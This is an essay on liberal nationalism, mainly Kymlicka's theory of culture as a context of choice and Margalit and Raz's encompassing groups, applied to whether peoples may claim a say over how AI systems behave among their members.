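# Liberal Nationalism and a People's Say over AI

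## What the liberal nationalists defend and against whom

Liberal nationalism is the view in political philosophy that membership of a nation or cultural group matters morally and politically because of what it does for individuals, and that individual rights limit what anyone may do in the group's name. The modern debate began around 1990 and was about states, minorities, schools and borders, but it now also bears on AI. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the AI systems that people all over the world use to write, look things up and ask for advice. The systems come with cultural habits and moral assumptions built in. Liberal nationalism is one of the few theories that might justify a people's right to some say over how these systems behave among its members.

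Cosmopolitans doubt that any such right exists. They hold that individuals everywhere are the basic units of moral concern and that nationality makes no fundamental difference to what others owe them. Applied to AI, the strongest form of this view implies that the same norms should govern these systems everywhere and that peoples, as peoples, have no special say in setting them. A Korean user and a Kenyan user have the same claim to fair treatment.

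In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) sets out the usual case for a common standard. People share basic needs, AI can worsen discrimination in any country, and human rights offer a basis that many policy documents already use. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that one of these documents, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, also lists cultural diversity among its foundations. Coeckelbergh then reports the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's objection that Western countries have often shaped the human-rights agenda, and that some cultures give individual rights less weight than the good of the community. Coeckelbergh prefers common ground that emerges from dialogue between cultures, and counts nationalism and calls for digital sovereignty among the obstacles to it.

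Liberal nationalists accept individual rights and start from individuals, as cosmopolitans do, so they do not need Wong's objection. They disagree with cosmopolitans about what individuals need, and about whether a group must have some control over its common life for its members to get it.

Cosmopolitans, relativists and liberal nationalists would approach a dispute over a place name differently. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) noted that ChatGPT still wrote "Sea of Japan" where the South Korean government prefers "East Sea". A cosmopolitan might want one rule for everybody, perhaps both names in every answer. A relativist would say that each culture has its own correct name. A liberal nationalist has to ask whether the choice of name narrows the lives open to individual Koreans, lowers their sense of their own worth, or makes their common affairs harder to run. If it does none of these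 things, there is no claim, even if a government objects strongly. The Japanese can ask the same questions about the name "East Sea".

The two camps are closer than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) separates strict cosmopolitans, who give no extra weight to compatriots, from moderate ones, who accept some special duties to them. It also describes cosmopolitans who think cultural attachments matter a good deal but deny that a person's identity must come from one bounded culture (Jeremy Waldron is the best known). *Culture, Context and Equality* (Ashcroft 2013) argues that someone can accept cosmopolitan claims about justice without accepting those about culture, and vice versa. A cosmopolitan can therefore want an AI system that writes good Korean, since millions of individuals would benefit from one. But the cosmopolitan denies that the Korean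 people, as a body, has authority over it.

People who are not nationalists can also object to a single moral doctrine for every chatbot. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that such a doctrine would reproduce "cultural hegemony at scale", and rejects relativism in the same passage. Its remedy is a system that can represent several conceptions of the good, but this does not give any people power over the system. *Sovereign AI* (2025), by authors at the consultancy Accenture, considers national AI projects from the standpoint of the cosmopolitan theorist David Held and concludes that they are potentially a problem but might be a stepping stone to cosmopolitan governance.

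### The five authors

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher at Queen's University, published *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* in 1989 and *Multicultural Citizenship* in 1995. Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, wrote the essay "National Self-Determination" in 1990. Yael Tamir, an Israeli political theorist who later served as education minister, published *Liberal Nationalism* in 1993. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, published *On Nationality* in 1995.

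The liberal nationalists were reviving an older idea, which Miller, in *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism* (2020), dates to the revolutions of the late 1840s, when Giuseppe Mazzini and John Stuart Mill joined demands for personal freedom to the cause of peoples under imperial rule. For a long time afterwards, nationalism was mostly a cause of the authoritarian right, and liberals such as Karl Popper and Friedrich Hayek regarded it as a relapse into tribal feeling. Miller adds that few theorists now call themselves liberal nationalists, although most Western governments act like them by keeping broadly liberal constitutions, putting national interests first abroad and promoting a national culture at home.

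The label fits some of the five better than others. Kymlicka writes mainly about the rights of minority cultures within a larger state, and Ashcroft treats him as a liberal multiculturalist. He belongs here because he too argues from an individual's need for a culture to a claim on behalf of the group.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Nationalism*, Miller lists three beliefs that all nationalists hold: that nations are real and valuable, that their members owe one another duties they do not owe to everybody, and that nations have a claim to self-determination, which may or may not mean a state of their own. The belief about special duties matters mainly in Miller's and Tamir's arguments. The case for a people's say over AI depends much more on the first and third beliefs, and the other three authors defend versions of both, for cultures or groups if not always for "nations".

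Miller also separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that liberalism and nationalism are compatible, in that a society can protect a wide range of ways of living and still have, and promote, a national identity. The strong thesis is that liberalism needs nationality. Some of its defenders argue from the trust that democracy requires, some from the solidarity behind a welfare state, and some from culture as a "context of choice", the options a person has when deciding how to live, along with their meanings. For AI, the weak thesis shows only that a liberal state is permitted to fund or favour its own culture. Showing that a people has a *claim* on a foreign developer seems to require something nearer the strong thesis, because a claim needs an interest weighty enough to put others under a duty.

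Miller argues that cosmopolitans who say no real liberal can be a nationalist are begging the question. A liberal believes in personal freedom and human rights. Whether a world of separate nations or a world government would serve these better is an open question, and so is whether citizens should feel a special responsibility for one another. Miller's reply leaves liberal nationalism possible without showing that cosmopolitans are wrong.

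Miller defines the nation by its culture, whereas ethnic nationalists define it by descent. That culture can include language, religion, literature, sport, landscape and political institutions, and a person can be a full member without sharing all of them. Every part of the culture must also stay open to criticism and change. In the reference article *Nation and nationalism*, Miller (2017) also distinguishes liberal nationalism from authoritarian nationalism, which permits rulers to impose a national culture by force.

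It is debatable how much of this is distinctively liberal. *The Liberal / Conservative Nationalism Divide* (Daniel 2022) compares Miller with the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton and finds that the content of the national identity they describe is much the same. Daniel thinks they differ on the aims of the identity and on who takes part in forming it. If that is right, reading a people's demands on an AI company would not be enough to tell whether they are liberal, because the process behind the demands would matter as much as their content.

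Liberal nationalism differs more subtly from communitarianism. Communitarians such as Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer objected in the 1980s that liberals pictured people as standing apart from their communities and choosing their aims independently of them. They held that family, faith and nation partly make up who a person is. Kymlicka agrees that culture matters for choice and self-respect but, as Ashcroft explains, he keeps the liberal view that a person can step back from any aim and revise it. On his view, culture is an unchosen circumstance within which people choose. It has claims because people need it, and would lose them if people stopped needing it.

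An AI system that steered its users back to their ancestral customs might please some communitarians, but it would not suit Kymlicka, whose case rests on people being able to examine those customs and drop them. The five differ in how far they are from communitarianism. Daniel places Miller on the communitarian side, and Ashcroft argues that Kymlicka's best replies to his cosmopolitan critics either fail or put him on that side too.

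### Where an AI system gets its values

A people that wants a say over an AI system needs to know which part of it to influence. Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model then becomes most likely to produce whatever that text treats as normal. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh 2026) describes this text as overwhelmingly Western and in English.

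The developer then trains the model further on judgements about its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer, so it matters who these people are and what guidance they follow. Many developers also write principles for the model's conduct. In constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against such principles during training, and its judgements replace some of the human ones.

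Together, these stages largely determine the system's default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the deploying organisation has told it otherwise. That organisation, such as a bank or a school, can add standing instructions that users normally do not see. Users can then add their own settings and requests.

The legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh think the early stages matter far more than the late ones. In their view, the training data builds the majority's way of thinking into the model, and later adjustments change its output but not what it "knows". They conclude that the law must apply to the training itself. One of their examples is Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to generate diverse images. This example shows that a crude late correction can go badly wrong, but it does not show that late corrections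 cannot work.

On the other side, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, used a case study of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue that a system's fit with a culture depends on how people structure their interaction with it. One case study of an old model doesn't settle much either. But if instructions and settings can produce most of that fit, a people may need only good local deployment. Otherwise, it needs access to the training or a model of its own.

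### What "a say" can mean

A say over AI here means any recognised power of a group to influence how AI systems used among its members behave. Such powers vary widely.

| Form of say | What the group can do | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell a developer what its members want, without power to insist | Any stage, if the developer listens |
| Local adaptation | Adjust a general model to its language and customs | Later training, instructions, sometimes written principles |
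| Public funding of its own model | Pay for a national model, one that serves a particular language or country | Potentially every stage, including training data |
| Conditions on deployment | Require certain behaviour of any system on offer to its members | Mainly defaults and instructions |
| Veto | Keep a system out altogether | Whether members can use the system at all |

Policy writers mostly take positions in the middle of this range. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers self-sufficiency in AI a "logistical impossibility for most countries". It proposes thinking instead in terms of agency under interdependence, which includes being able to adapt systems to local languages and cultures and to influence global standards. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies, with cultural and linguistic inclusion as one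 motive among several. Both views are consistent with Miller's account of self-determination, which he treats as a matter of degree. He points out that a formally sovereign state may lack self-determination if a stronger neighbour in practice decides what it does.

The forms of a say lower in the table are harder to justify, and the difficulty rises most after public funding. An argument that justifies a subsidy may be far too weak to justify a ban. A government that pays for a Welsh or Estonian model adds an option at taxpayers' expense, and nobody loses a tool. A government that sets conditions on foreign systems changes what its own citizens can use, and a veto takes a system away from people who may want it, including people who want it because it does not share their neighbours' opinions.

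Governments also want control of AI for reasons unrelated to these philosophers' arguments. In E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, "AI nationalism" means using AI to advance national interests by protecting domestic firms, projecting power abroad and embedding national values in code. A liberal nationalist might support some of the same policies, but would have to justify each by its effect on individuals.

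### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for a people's say over AI runs as follows.

1. Membership of a cultural group serves a vital interest of individuals.
2. That interest depends on some condition of the group's culture.
3. AI systems affect that condition.
4. Giving the group a say over those systems is a fitting and permissible way to secure it.

The five philosophers argue for steps 1 and 2, but they differ on what the interest is and what it depends on. Kymlicka argues that people have an interest in choosing how to live, which requires a secure culture with a good range of options. For Margalit and Raz, the interest is largely in self-respect and belonging, which depend on how the group fares and how others regard it. Tamir shares Kymlicka's concern with choice, while Miller puts more weight on the trust and solidarity that a shared public culture makes possible.

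These differences also affect who would have the say over AI. In his encyclopedia entry, Miller borrows the philosopher Chaim Gans's distinction between cultural and statist nationalists. Cultural nationalists begin with people's interest in keeping up their culture across generations, while statist nationalists begin with what a state needs from a common culture to be democratic and just. A cultural argument could support the Sámi or the Catalans, who have no state, whereas a statist argument supports Norway and Spain.

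Step 3 is a factual claim, and it needs evidence about the condition identified in step 2. Suppose a chatbot writes clumsy Icelandic, which is a nuisance for Icelanders. If the condition that matters is the security of Icelandic as a language for the whole of life, someone has to show that the clumsy output makes people use Icelandic less. If the condition is respect, the evidence has to concern how Icelanders perceive the output. Proof that AI systems lean towards American opinions is also not enough, since that lean may not change the culture of the people who read the output.

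Step 4 needs its own moral and political argument. The five do argue that groups should control schools, official languages or territory, and some of that reasoning may carry over. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because a foreign company usually owns the model, the same model serves many peoples at once, and much of its use is private conversation in which a person may be asking about the very things the neighbours disapprove of. Giving a group a say also competes with other remedies, such as better products, more choice for users, or general rules that protect everyone.

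None of the five appears to have applied the theory to AI. None of the eight Oxford University Press books up to 2025 that Kymlicka lists in *Biography* is about AI, and the two most recent, written with Sue Donaldson, are about animals. Raz died in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Marx and Tiefensee (2015) did bring Donaldson and Kymlicka's work into the field of AI, but their subject was the moral status of robots. The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction that takes its premises about culture from the five and adds the application to AI.

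The nearest thing to it in print is Abiri and Towfigh's essay. They quote Kymlicka's remark that a state unavoidably promotes some cultural identities and so disadvantages others, and they find a similar imbalance in AI models. They argue that a minority school can choose its own books but cannot build its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model), which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires more text than most minority languages have. This is a serious argument for step 3. Cost matters less for local adaptation, which starts from a model that someone else has already paid for. And the harm they describe, a majority's way of knowing becoming everyone's baseline, is not obviously the harm that Kymlicka's theory condemns. People can live with a foreign baseline and still have a culture that gives them plenty to choose from. Whether they can do so for long depends on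 what Kymlicka thinks a culture provides.

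## Kymlicka: culture as the setting in which people choose

Kymlicka came to minority rights through a dispute about liberalism. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, Kymlicka (2016) recalls that in the mid-1980s he was puzzled that fellow progressives found liberal theories of justice too individualistic, until he read Charles Taylor. Taylor argued that people become able to choose independently only in a certain kind of society and culture, so anyone who values independent choice should want the state to protect that culture. Taylor thought liberals could not agree to this because they pictured individuals as self-sufficient and wanted the state to stay neutral between ways of life. The examples were Canadian liberals who had opposed measures to protect Aboriginal and Québécois cultures.

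Kymlicka accepted the first half of this but rejected the second. *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) argues that liberals can care about culture for liberal reasons. *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) develops that argument into a theory of which groups may claim which rights.

### From free choice to a secure culture

Kymlicka's argument starts from two conditions for a life to go well, which Perry (2014) explains in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*. People have to lead their lives "from the inside", by their own beliefs about what is worth doing, and they have to be free to question and change those beliefs. Forcing a better value on someone doesn't improve their life. But a person who has never come across an alternative hasn't examined their own way of life. Liberals usually infer from this that people need civil liberties and an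 education.

Kymlicka adds that people need options to choose from. They form a way of life from the roles and pursuits that already exist around them, taking up some, rejecting others and altering a few. Kymlicka calls culture a "context of choice" because it supplies these options and gives them their significance. For example, signing a register in front of an official counts as getting married only because of a shared practice, which also determines whether marriage is a solemn commitment or a tax arrangement.

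De Schutter (2016), in *The Liberal Linguistic Turn*, traces Kymlicka's idea of culture back to Johann Gottfried Herder, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that a native language is the first world a person sees. In Herder's tradition, a language not only conveys thoughts people already have but also shapes the thoughts and possibilities open to them. Kymlicka made this idea liberal in two ways. He values culture because freedom depends on it, and he holds that nobody may destroy freedom to protect a culture.

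Perry doubts the strict version of Kymlicka's claim, that options have meaning for people only through their own society's culture. Someone in a country with no baseball fields could still come to love the game, though they would struggle to find other players. That seems right, so Kymlicka's "only" is too strong. But most people get most of their sense of what is worth doing from the culture around them, and few can keep up a pursuit for long if nobody nearby recognises it. The argument can proceed from this weaker claim.

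Kymlicka next borrows from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's "primary goods" are things people need whatever their aims, such as liberty, opportunity and the conditions of self-respect. To work out what justice requires, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be. Kymlicka argues that such people would want secure membership of a culture for the same reason they would want liberty, since without it they could not form or revise any plan. Rawls could leave culture off his list only by assuming a country with a single culture, where everyone's membership is already secure. Kymlicka added in 1989 that contempt for a culture damages its members' self-respect, an idea that Margalit and Raz take much further.

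In *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, Callan asks what culture adds to liberty and a good education, which also give people meaningful options and the ability to judge them. If an Aboriginal child in Canada had full liberty and a good education, what would still be missing? Callan finds no answer in Kymlicka's 1989 book and thinks liberal theory still lacks one. A defender of Kymlicka could reply that education cannot replace culture, because every school teaches in some language and prepares its pupils for some society. But a liberal state could then answer that the majority's language and society are enough.

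### When insecurity becomes an injustice

If everyone needs a secure culture, only those who lack one have a complaint. Kymlicka's main example in 1989 was the Aboriginal peoples of Canada, whose cultures are not secure. If they cannot decide who belongs to their communities, newcomers can outnumber them, outvote them and change the rules on who may own land. Being outbid for land or resources can also threaten their communities. A white Canadian who loses a bid in the north loses only the land or resources, but an Aboriginal bidder may have to win to keep a community in existence, something white bidders do not have to pay for.

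The claim of injustice rests on the fact that nobody chooses which of these positions to be born into. Kymlicka shares a view now known as luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should bear the consequences of their choices but that a just society makes up for disadvantages they did not choose. Someone with a taste for expensive wine has no claim to a subsidy, but someone born into a people whose language the surrounding society does not use can have a claim because, as Ashcroft explains, that circumstance is unchosen. Special rights over land, language or government offset the disadvantage. On this view they are not a privilege, since the majority has the same security without having to ask for it. The claim belongs to individuals. *The Value of Cultural Belonging*, an essay on the 1989 book, notes that Kymlicka denies that groups are independent sources of moral claims.

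The Canadian case is too compelling to be a good test of Kymlicka's premise. Settlers and governments took Aboriginal land, broke treaties and put children through coercive schooling. As Callan points out, these wrongs would call for redress even if nobody had thought of a right to culture. A reader may therefore support Aboriginal rights because of these wrongs, without accepting Kymlicka's premise. Ashcroft also finds it unclear what distinguishes a "weak" culture from a strong one. This is a serious gap, because a theory that treats insecurity as an injustice needs a way to tell how insecure a culture is.

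Kymlicka argues that the state can't leave culture alone as it does religion, though many liberals would say it should. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its schools, courts and offices in some language, and that language gets public support. In *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, Spinner-Halev (2016) gives the example of someone who speaks only Breton and so has far fewer opportunities in France than a French speaker. Public holidays, history lessons and internal borders also favour some groups over others. On this argument, minority rights correct a bias that the state has already introduced.

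Callan accepts that the state is not neutral but denies that this alone makes it unfair, since nearly every policy affects some groups more than others. Callan prefers the approach of the political theorist Alan Patten, who argues in *Equal Recognition* (2014) that the state should be even-handed in what it supports. For example, a town council might divide its recreation budget between ice rinks and football pitches roughly according to how many people want each. Similarly, a linguistic minority can expect some public services in its own language only if it is large enough, and other needs, such as the education of disabled children, may outweigh its claim.

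Kymlicka replies that this mistakes what states are doing. Patten describes public institutions as having a cultural "format", much as a printed text has to have some typeface. Kymlicka says that a real state that picked Helvetica would not treat the choice as a technicality. It would tell its citizens that they are Helveticans, who belong together and have a right to govern themselves in Helveticaland. A majority that uses the state to build a nation this way applies a double standard if it calls a minority's similar wishes divisive.

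This is a better argument than the one from unequal effects, but it appeals to consistency between peoples and would hold even if nobody's freedom depended on culture. It applies to bodies that build nations, so anyone who wants to extend it to a company that makes AI systems needs a further argument.

### What has to survive, and who may protect it

A theory about people's freedom to revise their lives cannot require a culture to stay as it is. In 1989 Kymlicka therefore distinguished a culture's structure from its character. The character is what the members believe and do at a given time, including the churches they attend and the parties they vote for. The structure is the cultural community itself, which is the setting in which they choose. Members may change the character as they please, and only the structure has a claim to protection. Kymlicka's example is the Quiet Revolution of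 the 1960s, when Quebec's schools, politics and religious life changed within a few years. The Québécois remained a community with its own options afterwards.

Callan compares this with China's Cultural Revolution, when the population remained but institutions collapsed, and people lost the conditions for planning a life. Quebec's institutions were flexible enough to keep the peace while nearly everything else changed. The structure therefore has to include working institutions as well as a surviving population, which means that some of the character matters too. Kymlicka conceded in 2016 that he had never drawn the line between structure and character precisely.

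*Multicultural Citizenship* replaces it with a more definite idea, the "societal culture", which offers its members ways of life across the full range of human activities, including education, religion, recreation and work, in public and in private. A societal culture usually has a territory and a shared language, and Kymlicka comes close to equating societal cultures with nations. The definition fits the argument about choice, since a group can hardly provide a good range of options if its members have to leave it to study or find a job.

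The definition also excludes many groups. Spinner-Halev guesses that a societal culture needs at least a million members. The Catalans and the Québécois would qualify, but many Indigenous peoples, with whom Kymlicka began, might not. Kymlicka answers that weakened cultures can recover in the right conditions, and that a state should not benefit from having undermined one. Spinner-Halev asks how a people of a few thousand could run universities and an economy in its own language.

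Perry sees a dilemma here. If a societal culture must already have its own institutions, then minorities that have lost theirs to the state do not qualify. If the potential for institutions is enough, it is hard to see why Catholics would not qualify, since their church has more schools than many national minorities do.

Kymlicka holds that national minorities may claim self-government and a full set of institutions in their own language, while immigrants may claim only fair terms for joining their new society, such as a Sikh's right to wear a turban in the Canadian Mounted Police. In 1995 he argued that immigrants had given up the stronger claim by choosing to leave their home countries. Spinner-Halev doubts that people who flee poverty choose freely, and adds that liberals do not normally let people sign away basic rights. By 2016 Kymlicka was arguing, more convincingly, that giving newcomers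 a self-governing piece of someone else's country would repeat what colonial settlers did.

The theory also limits what any group may do with its rights. In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), Kymlicka distinguishes between external protections, which shield a group from the economic or political decisions of the larger society, and internal restrictions, such as penalties for abandoning a custom, which shield it from dissent among its own members. He argues that liberals can accept external protections, unless a group uses them to dominate another group, but should be sceptical of internal restrictions. Some liberals who otherwise agree with Kymlicka would allow a few internal restrictions, provided members can really leave.

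The distinction follows from the argument. If culture matters because it enables people to examine how they live, a measure that stops them from doing so removes the reason for protecting the culture. But one measure can both protect a culture from outside pressure and restrict its members. A rule that keeps foreign broadcasters out may protect a small country's television industry from a much larger market, but it also stops citizens from watching what they want. Kymlicka sorts measures mainly by their aim, but viewers lose the channel whatever the aim.

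### Lives made of fragments

The argument so far rests on the assumption that each person has one culture. Waldron (1992), in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, starts instead from the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self as a mixture. Waldron agrees that options get their meaning from culture, but it does not follow that they must all get it from the same one. Options may reach people as "items or fragments from a variety of cultural sources" (quoted in De Schutter). If so, people need a good supply of cultural materials, which they can have even if a particular culture declines. Waldron also warns that allegiance to a community can bring old hatreds of the neighbours along with old traditions.

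Kymlicka answers that Waldron has described life inside one large culture. An Irish-American who eats Chinese food and reads Grimm's fairy tales to her children is using the many options that English-speaking American society offers because it is diverse, not moving between societal cultures. De Schutter goes further and allows that some people have two societal cultures, each of which gives them a framework for their choices. A bilingual person in Catalonia can read the same foreign news in Catalan and in Spanish, and can discover yoga or a Scandinavian novel through either language.

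The reply saves the argument but limits what counts as a harm. If a societal culture can take in Grimm, yoga and Korean smartphones and remain the same culture, the arrival of foreign material is no sign that anything is wrong. Someone who complains that a culture is filling up with imports has not yet described a harm under Kymlicka's theory.

It is also less clear what it means to belong to such a culture. Perry describes an American Jew whose life is American in many ways but who takes her main values from a Jewish way of life. She seems to belong to two comprehensive cultures, yet Kymlicka has to count her as a member of American culture first. Patten sets out a related charge, that multiculturalists picture cultures as bounded and homogeneous. Kymlicka can accept that no culture is homogeneous, and his reply to Waldron depends on it. But his argument still requires cultures distinct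 enough for a law to protect one of them, and people who live mainly inside one. Living mainly inside one culture is plausible for a monolingual farmer in rural Quebec, but much less so for many people in Montreal.

### Some culture, or one's own?

The most common objection is that even if people need a whole culture, Kymlicka's argument gives them no right to their own. Margalit and Halbertal (1994), in *Liberalism and the Right to Culture*, imagine a minority culture disappearing under the influence of a larger one. Its members don't want to join the larger culture, but they can, and they would find plenty of meaningful options there, so it is hard to see what Kymlicka could object to.

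Something close to this has happened. Pierre Trudeau, as Canada's prime minister, wanted to end the separate recognition of Indigenous peoples and bring them into Canadian society, not leave them without a culture. De Schutter gives an older example from 1794, when the Abbé Grégoire presented the National Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, with a report on why and how to wipe out the country's regional dialects. Grégoire agreed with Herder that language shapes what people can think and choose, so he wanted everyone to speak French and have the same ideas and opportunities. Herder concluded from the same premise that languages deserve protection, so the premise alone is not enough to determine which of them was right.

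Margalit and Halbertal defend a right to one's own culture, but they disagree with Kymlicka about whether freedom can be its foundation. They base the right on the part that culture plays in a person's identity, and by culture they mean the way of life of a large group such as a nation or a religious community. The summary in Social Research's *Liberalism* (1994) begins with a right to maintain that way of life without interference, as long as it harms nobody, and adds a right to recognition at a further level.

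One reply is that leaving a culture is too great a burden. Kymlicka wrote in 1989 that people cannot simply erase their upbringing, and pointed to the failure of attempts to assimilate American Indians. In 1995 he compared emigrants to monks who take a vow of poverty, arguing that people may choose to give up something important but that justice cannot require everyone to do so.

Leaving one's culture is a real hardship, but how hard it is varies a great deal. Callan moved from Canada to Stanford and found the same chain stores and the same academic conversations. A student from a Latino farming community a hundred miles from Stanford might find the move there far more wrenching, even though she would stay in the same country. Callan adds that for somebody in a very poor place, staying may be more like the monk's vow. Spinner-Halev notes that many attempts at assimilation succeeded, and that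 many of today's large national cultures absorbed smaller ones this way. The hardship of leaving is therefore a strong objection to forcing people out of their culture, especially into a very different one, but a much weaker objection to a change they would find easy.

Kymlicka offered a second reply in a footnote to *Politics in the Vernacular*. He admitted that either culture could satisfy a person's interest in freedom, but argued that people identify with one of them, and that this is a strong reason to satisfy the interest in that culture. The philosopher Chaim Gans likewise treats freedom and identity as two separate interests.

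De Schutter thinks this answers Margalit and Halbertal but concedes too much. The original argument was powerful because every liberal already cares about freedom. Not every liberal agrees that justice requires the state to satisfy people's sense of identity, so that claim now needs its own argument. Once a second consideration is used to select the culture, others can compete with it, including two that Grégoire would have welcomed. Economic equality might favour the majority language because it leads to better jobs, and democracy might favour it because citizens could then argue with one another directly.

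De Schutter's reply tries to show, from freedom alone, why people need their own culture rather than just any culture. Adults have already made choices from a particular set of options. Freedom includes being able to carry on with what they have chosen, and for that they need the culture in which they chose it. A woman who has spent twenty years writing and performing comic verse in Welsh would have thousands of options if she had to live entirely in English, more than before, but what she has made of her life would no longer make sense to anyone around her. De Schutter accepts that people in her position can rebuild, by translating what they can and finding a place in the new language, but says that such repairs are never complete.

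This is the best of the three replies, because it explains the loss using values liberals already hold. It is stronger the more closely a person's plans are tied to one culture. The Welsh poet has a great deal to lose and a Welsh dentist rather less, though the dentist also has friendships, jokes and political opinions that would not carry over well into another culture.

The argument from freedom also supports protecting a culture only for a limited time. Babies have made no choices, so in principle any culture would do for them. De Schutter answers that babies need parents, and that parents can raise a child well only in a language and a set of stories they know themselves. This answer supports protecting the culture for the next generation. Over several generations, De Schutter concedes, the argument cannot prevent a culture from changing beyond recognition or giving way to another. Nobody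 today can understand fifteenth-century Dutch without help, yet no Dutch speaker lost any freedom as the language changed. Brussels went from mainly Dutch-speaking to mainly French-speaking in about a century. Where children grow up bilingual and grandchildren lean towards the stronger language, each generation may have a full range of options.

De Schutter does not think such changes are always regrettable. A state may promote a standard language alongside its dialects, or Europeans may build a shared identity alongside their national ones, if there are good reasons of equality or democracy to do so. The change must be slow, and people must keep the setting they already have. This is a large concession for a liberal nationalist. On De Schutter's account, freedom gives living Welsh speakers a claim to go on living in Welsh, but it gives nobody a claim that people will still speak Welsh in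 two hundred years.

### What Kymlicka conceded

In his 2016 essay, Kymlicka replies to De Schutter, Callan, Spinner-Halev and other critics, and accepts most of their criticisms. He agrees that the link between freedom and culture is looser than he claimed in 1989. It may not hold for very small cultures, or over a long enough period. A state can usually respect people's interest in a cultural setting in more than one way, so that interest does not determine what the state should do.

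Kymlicka also grants that other reasons often matter at least as much. A minority may appeal to historic injustice, a treaty, or its domination by a majority, and these grounds more directly justify some policies that he once defended as protecting culture. Indigenous peoples in Canada mostly speak of decolonisation, land and treaty rights, and Kymlicka accepts that presenting their claims as requests for cultural accommodation can make them seem less radical than they are. Other minorities joined a larger state by agreement, and may only want the majority to keep that agreement.

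Kymlicka still holds that liberals must ask whether each cultural policy leaves members free to challenge what they have inherited. He also thinks the additional reasons usually strengthen the case for minority rights. Callan expects them to weaken it more often than not, because other people's rights compete for the same money. Callan seems right about a school that must choose between bilingual classes and help for disabled pupils. Kymlicka's view is more convincing for a people whose land a state took by force, since tight budgets are no reason for that state to go on governing them. His later work continues this approach. *The Ethics of Membership in Multicultural Societies* (Kymlicka 2021) defends "multicultural nationalism" as an alternative to assimilation.

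These concessions matter to any people that has a grievance against a foreign company but no history of conquest or broken agreements with it. Danes who object to an American software firm, for example, must rely mainly on their interest in a context of choice, and Kymlicka now says that interest can be met in several ways.

### What a technology would have to do

New technologies change cultures all the time, and on Kymlicka's theory most of these changes give nobody grounds for complaint. De Schutter counts technologies among the things that people routinely add to their language and fit into their own worldview. Spinner-Halev observes that the industrial revolution left many people feeling lost, as new devices do today. Society may owe such people help, but it is far from clear that anyone has violated their rights.

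The argument applies to a technology only if it affects the structure of a culture. Suppose a foreign streaming service leads Danes to watch mostly American drama. Their tastes change, and perhaps their ideas about marriage and the police, but these are changes in the culture's character. Now suppose that hospitals, banks and shops adopt software that works only in English, until nobody can train as a nurse or run a shop in Danish. People who live in Danish have then lost options. Kymlicka holds that in industrial countries a language stays alive only if people use it in public life.

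The loss would also have to affect people now alive and happen faster than they can adapt. Given De Schutter's concession, a gradual shift to English over four generations would not count if each generation had enough options. An awkward consequence is that the more Danes are fluent in English, the fewer of them the software would leave without enough options, and the weaker their claim. A bilingual Dane whose career depends on Danish could still complain, for the same reason as the Welsh poet.

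How the technology arrived also matters. Kymlicka thinks it right that a culture's character should change through its members' own choices, but he distinguishes learning from the larger world from being "swamped by it", and says that smaller nations may need powers of self-government to control the direction and speed of change. A technology that people adopt willingly does not fit neatly into either category, and his theory does not explain how to classify it. Each Danish shopkeeper who buys the English software makes a sensible decision, but none of them has decided that shopkeeping in Danish should end. The claim looks stronger if no decent Danish product was on sale, because the shopkeepers were then in much the same position as the Aboriginal bidders in northern Canada, who had to pay for something that others got for nothing. It is much weaker if the shopkeepers passed over a good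 Danish product.

A technology that unsettled every culture equally, including English-speaking ones, would raise no question of fairness between them. If all these conditions hold, the theory supports funding or requiring a Danish version well before it supports keeping the English software out.

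## Margalit and Raz: self-respect, belonging and who should decide

A Dane who speaks fluent English has only a weak claim under Kymlicka's theory, but she may still be hurt if the people around her start to treat Danish as a language for peasants. In *National Self-Determination* (Journal of Philosophy, 1990), Margalit and Raz count that kind of hurt among the reasons for letting a group govern itself. They also ask who should decide whether a group needs to govern itself, a question Kymlicka's argument about choice leaves open.

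Margalit and Raz examine a group's right to determine whether a territory becomes, or remains, a separate state. They think this right rests on the broader value of self-government, by which they mean a group having general political power over its own affairs. They take as given a world divided among states and peoples, and do not ask whether some other arrangement would be better.

### Which groups count

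Margalit and Raz begin by asking what benefits self-government might bring, rather than by defining a nation. They then look for the features that would let a group enjoy those benefits. If nations lacked these features, international law would be recognising the wrong groups. Margalit and Raz identify six such features by comparing peoples with groups that plainly have no right to a state, such as Tottenham football supporters and people who read fiction.

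1. The group has a common culture that covers many important parts of life, such as work, family, food, holidays and art.
2. People who grow up in the group take on this culture, which shapes their tastes and the options open to them.
3. Membership depends partly on mutual recognition. To belong, a person normally needs other members to accept that they do.
4. Membership matters to how people see themselves, and is one of the main facts by which others identify them.
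5. Membership is a matter of belonging and not of achievement.
6. The group is too large for its members to know one another, so they rely on general signs such as ceremonies, manners and vocabulary.

They call a group with all six features an "encompassing group".

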